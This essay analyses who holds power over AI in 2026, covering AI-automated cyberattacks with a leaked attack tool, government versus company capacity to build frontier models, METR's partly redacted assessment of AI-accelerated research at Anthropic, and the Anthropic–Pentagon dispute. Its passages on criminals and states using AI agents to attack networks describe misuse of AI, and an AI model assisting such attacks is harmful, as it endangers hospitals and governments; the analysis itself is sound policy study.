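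In October the engineer said that criminals had abused Artex, denied responsibility for what they did, and took it down, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not show how many attackers there were. A developer who tried to withdraw published weights would face the same problem of copies continuing to spread.

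On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from Artex to AI attack tools in general. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says the campaigns date back to at least October and targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI identified no culprits and announced no arrests. This would be expected if small attackers are hard to identify, though investigators also keep names secret for other reasons.

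The size of the rise is harder to establish. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reported on December 1 that some security firms no longer had capacity for new clients and blamed AI, while other firms disagreed. Companies that sell protection also have an interest in reporting more danger. The British and American agencies have less reason to exaggerate, and they agree that there was a rise.

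The finding that the attacks are not novel is reassuring about preventing them, but it is weak evidence against the diffusion of power. The Kalashnikov was not the first automatic rifle, but it mattered because so many more people could obtain and use one. In July, Lawfare still described open-weight models as mainly making experts faster and unable to run a whole campaign by themselves. By November, the FBI was warning about people with minimal expertise, although humans still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

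### Who can pay and reorganise

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, offers a reason to doubt that cheap technology necessarily favours the weak. His adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains who takes up a new way of fighting by what it demands of them:

- Financial intensity is how much money an innovation requires. It is lower when each unit is cheap and businesses already make the technology for civilian customers.
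- Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change how it works. Horowitz looks at how much it experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is, since older organisations have more people with a stake in existing methods.

Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and organisational change, so few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons mainly require money and technical resources. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group must change its recruitment, training and beliefs about acceptable tactics to adopt it. Younger groups did so, whereas the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had established methods, did not. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that states do not always have the advantage, but also that acquiring a technology is only the first step.

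The theory applies differently to training AI and using it. Training at the frontier costs too much for small groups. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) warned in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that expensive training and cheap queries could leave AI in the hands of a few well-funded organisations. Small groups depend on those organisations for their models. If Z.ai, Moonshot and the other leading publishers of open weights stopped releasing them, perhaps on Beijing's orders, small groups would keep the models they already had, but these would gradually fall further behind the frontier.

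Even while open releases continue, closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up", according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI. This lead helps some defenders more than others. A bank with the newest model and well-maintained systems can stay ahead of a criminal whose model is six months old, but a hospital with unpatched software from 2019 may be vulnerable to a much older model.

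A small gang can use a model to attack without much money or reorganisation, but defending against it may require more of both. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave this as a reason for expecting AI to help attackers first. An attacker can let an AI agent try things without much caring if some fail, but a hospital cannot let an agent change its systems so freely. Before repairing an old system, the hospital also has to know that the system exists, find someone responsible for it and agree when to switch it off. By Horowitz's reasoning, large old organisations will adapt slowly, so small groups could have the advantage for some time, even against much richer targets.

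But a gang that breaks into a computer and steals data still has to sell it or extort money from the victim, then launder the proceeds without getting caught. Hacking helps armed groups even less, because they cannot hold a town by attacking a computer network. The events of autumn 2026 are evidence about cybercrime, but they are little evidence of whether AI will help armed groups fight.

### States use the same tools

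States can download open-weight models too, and they usually have more people and money to use them with. IT Pro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that in 2025 the NCSC expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive AI models in the period to 2027. It expected everyone else to rely on models made by others.

Hostile states were also behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water, according to the NCSC's head in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. That figure predates the autumn rise and covers only critical infrastructure, so it does not show who is behind most AI-assisted attacks. Microsoft later said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Artex against ConnectWise,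 an American company whose software other businesses use to manage their computers.

North Korea has gained much from tools that others built. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack software from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks North Korean hackers had used part of it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to win and keep programming jobs at American companies under false identities, earning money for the government. North Korea is poor and isolated, so it benefits from cheap technology for much the same reasons a criminal group does. But it is also a state with an army and nuclear weapons, and realists can easily fit it into their theories.

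Some of the power that seems to be spreading to small groups may therefore be going to weaker states. A victim may not be able to tell whether a state or a gang attacked it, because the two can leave similar traces when they use the same software. A government can hide behind criminals or be wrongly blamed for their attacks. This worsens the problem of uncertainty that Mearsheimer describes, because a government that cannot know its rival's intentions may also be unsure whether the rival has attacked it.

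After al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, Waltz argued in "The Continuity of International Politics" (2002) that terrorists are too weak to threaten a state's security or alter the distribution of power. His argument also holds for the attackers of autumn 2026, who did not change the ranking of the United States and China. But al-Qaeda's attacks led the United States into a twenty-year war in Afghanistan, which nobody could have predicted by counting great powers.

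## Who holds the capability, and could a government replace it?

The positions disagree about what would happen if a government tried to do without the AI companies. If it could rebuild their capability within a few months, the companies are contractors, and a state-centric theory loses little by leaving them out. If rebuilding would take years, the government has to bargain with the companies for that capability.

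A government might also be able to replace any one company but not all of them together. If the Pentagon falls out with Anthropic, it can buy from OpenAI or Google. The comparison to a contractor would then seem to fit each company but not the industry as a whole, which is what most of the published figures describe.

### Money

American investors put far more into AI than the American government does. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. That is a ratio of about 33 to 1, though it excludes military spending.

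Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about $20.4 billion in AI-related federal grants and contracts between 2013 and 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. A single year gives a fairer comparison. In 2024, public spending came to about $5.9 billion, and private investment was roughly 19 times as large. Only about $600 million of the public money was Defense Department contracts, though the procurement records behind these figures leave out classified work.

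Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make a bolder comparison in *AI and International Security*, a paper OpenAI published in February 2026. They call it "plausible" that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. OpenAI has an interest in looking strategically important. "Nearly every country" is also a low bar, because by the paper's own figures the United States spent more than seven times as much on defence research in 2016 as all the other OECD countries combined. The harder comparison is with the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing, which was about $140 billion in 2025. Private AI investment was about twice that, but much of the money pays for running commercial products rather than for research.

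These figures show only who pays for AI now. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could match the companies' spending if Congress wanted it to, but few other governments could.

The contrast between public and private money is also much less clear in China. State-run investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, and figures for private investment do not include this money.

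### Models and chips

Companies make nearly all the leading models. Epoch AI lists models as notable if they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI counts 95 for 2025, of which companies made 87, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. OpenAI had 19 entries and Anthropic had 7, but the list is better evidence of who is active than of who is ahead, because a specialised model counts as much as a frontier one.

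The companies' lead in computing power is more recent. In January 2019 Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer, at 13 megawatts. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, later reached 280 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI also reports that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 to 80 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

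Governments kept building AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for leading company systems. Over six years, that difference increases the performance of company systems relative to public ones about eightfold. So a government led quite recently and lost the lead by growing more slowly, which is a problem that money can fix.

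Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 per cent. Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

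OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. They rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A US government that wanted to replace Anthropic could therefore rent the data centres Anthropic uses, or try to compel their owners to make room, instead of starting by building its own. It would still need people who know how to train a frontier model.

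### People

Governments would find AI researchers harder to get than chips. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. The US government could get around this limit by having a contractor run an AI laboratory, as it does at Los Alamos.

Security clearances would be another obstacle. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, and many of them have gone to work in the United States. A classified laboratory would have trouble employing them, because the United States normally clears only its own citizens.

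xAI gives some idea of how long a newcomer takes to catch up. Musk founded the company in March 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model had the best published scores on several hard tests. Catching up therefore took a little over two years for a company with plenty of money and freedom to hire. It has since fallen behind and is not among the three leaders at the end of 2026.

Abu Dhabi's government has probably come closest to building a frontier model itself. A state-funded institute there trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon and released it in September 2023, when it was among the best open-weight models. The institute's later models fell well behind the frontier.

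### Knowledge of what the models can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026 when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and headcount.

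METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

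An earlier case shows how much private evidence can matter. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic added that it might plausibly exceed that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

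This is strong evidence of a gap between Anthropic and the public, but weaker evidence of a gap between Anthropic and the US government, because security agencies may have seen things that METR could not publish. Congress could also subpoena the full assessment, as Mowshowitz (2026) recommends in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But officials would still have to interpret what they received. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what much of the redacted evidence meant, even after working with it for weeks.

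If the redacted details would speed up a rival company, which is Anthropic's reason for withholding them, a government laboratory would presumably be slower without them. Meanwhile the frontier would keep moving. If a government project took two years to reach today's frontier, Anthropic would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in about four years, assuming METR's estimate is right and the pace holds.

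### Counting the poles

How many poles the AI world has depends on whether an analyst gives the chips to countries or to companies. A standard way to count unequal players is the effective number:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is one player's share of the total. If two players each have half, N is 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10, N is about 1.2, because the formula gives the smaller one little weight. Political scientists use this formula to count the parties in a parliament.

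For May 2025 Epoch AI gives the same shares of GPU cluster performance as Segal, about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing. Ignoring the small remainder:

N = 1 / (0.75² + 0.15²) = 1 / 0.585 ≈ 1.7

Now suppose that five companies hold the American share equally. The equal split is only an illustration. Each company has 15 per cent, the same as China:

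N = 1 / (6 × 0.15²) = 1 / 0.135 ≈ 7.4

Splitting China's share among five companies as well gives each of them 3 per cent:

N = 1 / (5 × 0.15² + 5 × 0.03²) = 1 / 0.117 ≈ 8.5

The middle result, 7.4 players, looks wrong because there are only six. This is because the shares add up to only 90 per cent, and leaving out the other 10 per cent has the same effect as dividing it among a huge number of tiny owners. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100 per cent removes the distortion.

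| Who counts as a player | Remainder ignored | Shares rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Five American companies and China | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Five American and five Chinese companies | 8.5 | 6.9 |

Actual holdings are less equal. Epoch AI estimates, as reproduced by longform.social, that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. By the same formula, these five are equivalent to about 4.1 companies with equal holdings. Using their proportions instead of an equal split lowers the 6.0 in the table to about 5.1.

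So the same chips give fewer than two poles or about six, depending only on how the analyst chooses to count them. Even the count by country fits poorly with Segal's description of the AI world as bipolar, because 1.4 and 1.7 are both noticeably below 2.

None of this makes Oracle a great power, since computing power is only a small part of what Waltz counted. An analyst also can't use the formula to choose a row of the table, because the choice depends on whether Washington can direct all five companies in a crisis. If it can, using the levers that governments have over them, the five behave as one and the first row is right. Otherwise, the lower rows are more accurate.

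### Fixed costs and private leadership

Drezner's *Technological Change and International Relations* (2019) sorts technologies by fixed cost, meaning what someone has to spend before the technology produces anything, and by whether the public or the private sector leads. The table includes an example of each kind.

| | Public sector leads | Private sector leads |
|---|---|---|
| High fixed cost | Prestige technology (nuclear weapons) | Strategic technology (airliners) |
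| Low fixed cost | Public technology (sanitation) | General-purpose technology (small drones) |

High fixed costs keep most competitors out, so the leaders tend to keep their lead longer. When private companies lead, a technology develops around what customers will pay for, and a government usually has to buy it.

Training a frontier model has a high fixed cost, as building airliners does. Running an open-weight model is closer to the case of small drones, because someone else has already paid the fixed cost. An argument about "AI" that doesn't separate training from running can therefore reach almost any conclusion about who holds power.

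Airliners also show that governments can break a private lead when the fixed cost is high. European governments backed Airbus from 1970 because American manufacturers dominated the market. They succeeded, but Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, 33 years later, and the result was another large company.

Governments can usually buy AI faster than they can build it, though they can be bad at buying. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). The decision-makers found the US Defense Department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne counts among the biggest obstacles to working with it. This supports the view of companies as willing contractors, but Bowne finished the work in February 2023, before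 frontier developers had much to sell to an army.

### Does it matter who invents?

If Ding is right that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it, all these measures are less important. Ding's evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production through many industries and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but the United States put computers to use more widely and stayed ahead.

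Ding attributes the difference to what he calls skill infrastructure. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can fit the new technology into existing work, not just a few brilliant laboratories. It also needs schools to train those engineers and technical standards that let them work together.

This favours the state-centric side, because governments pay for schools, influence standards, and can buy or download models that someone else invented. A great power would then only need to make sure that its factories, hospitals and armed forces use AI well, and wouldn't need to replace Anthropic. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, similarly compares a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory implies much the same.

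The supplier of a closed model can cut a customer off, whereas a factory that had bought an American machine tool in 1900 could keep using it even if the seller objected. But a customer who loses access can switch to an open-weight model, and those are only months behind. Ding's cases played out over decades, so losing a few months makes little difference.

The speed of AI progress is a more serious difficulty for Ding's argument. Pruet and colleagues describe two extreme cases, one in which AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, and another in which it improves so abruptly that a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. Ding's argument works well in the first case. In the second, the most advanced models could far surpass older ones before the older ones had spread widely, and it would matter a great deal who controlled the frontier. METR's estimate is some evidence that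 progress is speeding up, but only on well-specified tasks, and a doubling of the pace is far from an abrupt jump.

### What would settle it

Nobody has measured how long a government that decided to do without the companies would need before its own system could do the same work. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure for one part of this period, Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time between a policy decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. A full estimate would also include the time needed to hire researchers and recover the training methods that companies keep secret.

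The United States may be able to secure the computing power quickly, since the chips exist and most of their owners are American. Hiring the people and learning the methods would take longer. If xAI's two years are a fair guide, Washington could eventually replace the companies but would have to bargain with them in the meantime. Two years is a long time when models change every few months. Most other governments can't realistically replace the frontier developers, though they may do well enough with open-weight models if Ding is right.

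The US Department of Energy could test whether a government can replace the AI companies. In November 2025 an executive order put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, which Stanford HAI notes has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Within a month the department had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others. A government has little reason to build what it can easily buy, so these agreements don't show that the department needs the companies. If it trained its own model to within a few months of the frontier, without the companies' staff or methods, the case for treating them as contractors would be much stronger. If it tried in earnest and was still years behind, the companies would have a capability that even the richest government has to bargain for.

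## Who prevails when a government and a company disagree?

If the US government would need about two years to replace the frontier developers, it has to deal with them in the meantime, and it will sometimes want things that they don't. How such a dispute ends depends on three kinds of power:

- The power to punish: the government can make refusal expensive, for example by cancelling contracts.
- The power to compel: the government can get what it asked for despite the refusal. This includes stopping a company from doing something, which is usually easier than making it do work it objects to.
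- The power to replace: the government can get the same thing from someone else.

Walt's argument that governments prevail rests mostly on their power to punish companies by taking things away from them. But a government that can only punish may damage the company and still not get what it wanted.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They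 allowed offensive cyber operations and prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting the limits. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

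The Pentagon became more suspicious of Anthropic after one of the company's executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation.

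On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Punishing Anthropic as a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, which is hard to reconcile with compelling the company to supply Claude because it is too important to lose.

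Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied partly on a memo in which Michael called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

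### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic sued in both on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
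| Emergency request | Granted, March 26 | Refused, April 8 |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped the argument. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a copy of Claude it has already delivered, or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

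Lin found serious faults in the procedure too. The law requires the secretary to decide that no milder measure would be enough, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

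The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. The majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, explains that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Anthropic trains limits into each version of Claude, so on this reading it manipulates the product whatever its intentions. The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch but did not think this was decisive, because the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

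Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" refers to deceptive acts because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". On the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces its own contract can become a national security risk. CCIA's members have an interest in the narrow reading because they sell to the government, but Henderson's argument doesn't depend on CCIA's.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was illegally punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Katsas answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty and that the Pentagon acted only once the company refused the clause (reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). But the two restrictions had been in place for about two years, and Lin noted that the Pentagon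 had never called them a security risk before the dispute became public. Amodei refused the clause and criticised the government in the same statement, on February 26, so the timing doesn't show which of the two the government was reacting to.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

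### What each side lost

Neither side got what it asked for. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon kept to its rule that suppliers may not limit lawful uses, but it did not get Claude on those terms. It had other suppliers and showed that it could punish Anthropic, but it did not compel the company to do anything.

Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the increase to the injunction.

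The designation that survives is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that even the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But a designation can affect more work than it legally covers, because a cautious contractor may avoid Anthropic anyway. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

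The dispute also hurt the government. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, while it was using the model in a war. Contractors had to rework products they had built with it. Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

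Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it is unclear how much the act would have helped him. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so the Pentagon could already have broken it without the company knowing. The Pentagon lacked Anthropic's permission, and it lacked confidence in the next version of Claude. A law can make a company hand over a finished model, but it is much harder to make researchers do their best work on a new one for a purpose they oppose, because officials may not be able to tell a half-hearted effort from an honest failure. By the time of the final rulings, the Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version, and compulsion would have given it more reason to fear this.

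### The June export order

Anthropic wanted to sell its models worldwide, but the US government wanted to control which foreigners could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government issued an export order in June 2026, and when it took effect, the models went offline everywhere, including in the United States.

An order about foreigners may have had this result because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and an online service usually doesn't know its customers' nationality. Switching a model off for everyone is then the safest way to comply.

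Anthropic complied with the order immediately, and the government lifted it on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing it, following negotiations with the company. The shutdown hurt both sides. Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI or Google and might not come back, while American businesses lost a product that their government had no objection to their using. The government had shown that it could stop a frontier developer within days, but not that it could keep one stopped for long.

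Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's clause because the worst likely result was losing customers, which it could survive. It could not sensibly refuse the export order, because breaking US export law is a crime. A government is therefore in a much stronger position when it forbids something under an existing law than when it wants a company's cooperation.

### Ant Group and DeepSeek

China's best-known case of this kind involves finance rather than AI. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the Alipay payment app and arranged consumer loans. Banks supplied nearly all the money, and Ant kept only about 2 per cent of the loans on its own books. Regulators wanted Ant to carry more of the risk, but Jack Ma, who controlled the company, wanted light rules. In October 2020 he publicly accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops.

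Ant was about to sell shares worth roughly $34 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. On November 2 regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the sale.

Ant gave way on almost everything. It agreed to reorganise itself as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators fined the group about $1 billion. The share sale had valued Ant at more than $300 billion, but its 2023 offer to buy back shares valued it at about $79 billion.

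The Chinese government both punished Ant and compelled it to change, and no court stopped it. This also hurt the state, though how much is hard to measure. Investment in Chinese technology companies fell sharply in the following years, partly for other reasons, such as the pandemic and a weak property market. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting in Beijing and encouraged them to invest.

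DeepSeek's dealings with the state show a limit to this power. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, because Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology. DeepSeek tried, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. The attempt delayed the model's release.

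DeepSeek and the government did not openly disagree, and "encouraged" may mean less than an order. DeepSeek may have wanted the Huawei chips to work as much as the government did. But the company apparently did as it was asked, and the government still didn't get the result. The Shanghai exchange could stop a share sale with an announcement, whereas training a frontier model takes working chips and people with the skill to use them, which a company may lack even when it obeys. The Chinese government's greater authority over companies is therefore most useful for stopping something, and less useful for getting a company to produce something at the limit of its ability.

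### The cases against the predictions

The table compares the four cases with three of the positions. It leaves out the claim that power is spreading to small groups, which makes no prediction about a dispute between one government and one company.

| Case | What happened | States decide: the company gives way | Companies are actors: the company can hold out | Joint power: alternatives decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
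| Anthropic and the Pentagon | They parted, and the company paid a penalty | Wrong | Right | Right: both had alternatives |
| Export order | The company complied, then they negotiated | Right at first | Wrong at first | Right: waiting hurt both |
| Ant Group | The company gave way | Right | Wrong | Right: it had no other home market |
| DeepSeek | The company tried and failed | Right, but the state gained little | Not tested | Right: Nvidia's chips had no good substitute |

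The last column looks more convincing than it should, because each side's alternatives are easy to identify once the result is known. The Pentagon dispute is the only case with evidence from before the break. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them. The two sides then parted, which is likely when each has already said it can manage without the other.

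A defender of Waltz can reasonably object to the first row that the Pentagon didn't need Claude in particular, so failing to get it did not weaken the United States against China. Waltz's theory would face a harder test if a company refused to provide a capability that its government considered vital and no competitor had. No such refusal has become public.

### Disputes that nobody sees

Public disputes are a poor sample of what happens between governments and companies, because most disagreements probably end before anyone outside hears about them. A simple model shows which ones become public. Suppose that giving way would cost a company R, that the government would punish a refusal with probability p, and that the punishment would cost C. A company that cares only about these costs refuses when

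R > p × C

If giving way would cost a company $50 million, and refusing carries a 50% chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss from refusing is $500 million, so the company complies. Outsiders then see a routine contract. They see a refusal only when giving way would be unusually costly, or when the company thinks punishment is unlikely or bearable.

Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to refuse. It told the court that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders started the company, so its refusal is weak evidence of what a typical developer would do. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, but they may have kept quiet either because they agreed or because they were afraid.

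Even Anthropic had conceded more than the public knew. It had agreed to drop most of its restrictions before the dispute over the last two, and the lawsuit made public the emails that show how the negotiation went. If the Pentagon had accepted those two, the episode would probably have looked like an ordinary purchase, with no sign that the company had conceded anything.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises p for every other contractor. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If companies take that warning seriously, there will be fewer public disputes, and an observer who counts them could mistake stronger government control for agreement.

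Selection bias also hides cases in which companies prevail. A government that expects a refusal may not ask, or may ask for less. The administration asked little of developers in its June executive order, which could reflect the companies' influence, its own dislike of regulation, or both. So the missing cases do not all support the state-centric view, and nobody knows whether most of them do.

### Courts and the divided state

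The American government did not behave like a unitary actor in its dealings with Anthropic. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was removing Claude, which it considered a security risk, while the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos. Meanwhile, federal judges were deciding which of the president's and the secretary's orders could stand.

A realist could reply, with some evidence, that courts defer to the government when security is at stake. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority wrote in September that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks. This is close to Waltz's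 claim that states remake the rules "when the crunch comes".

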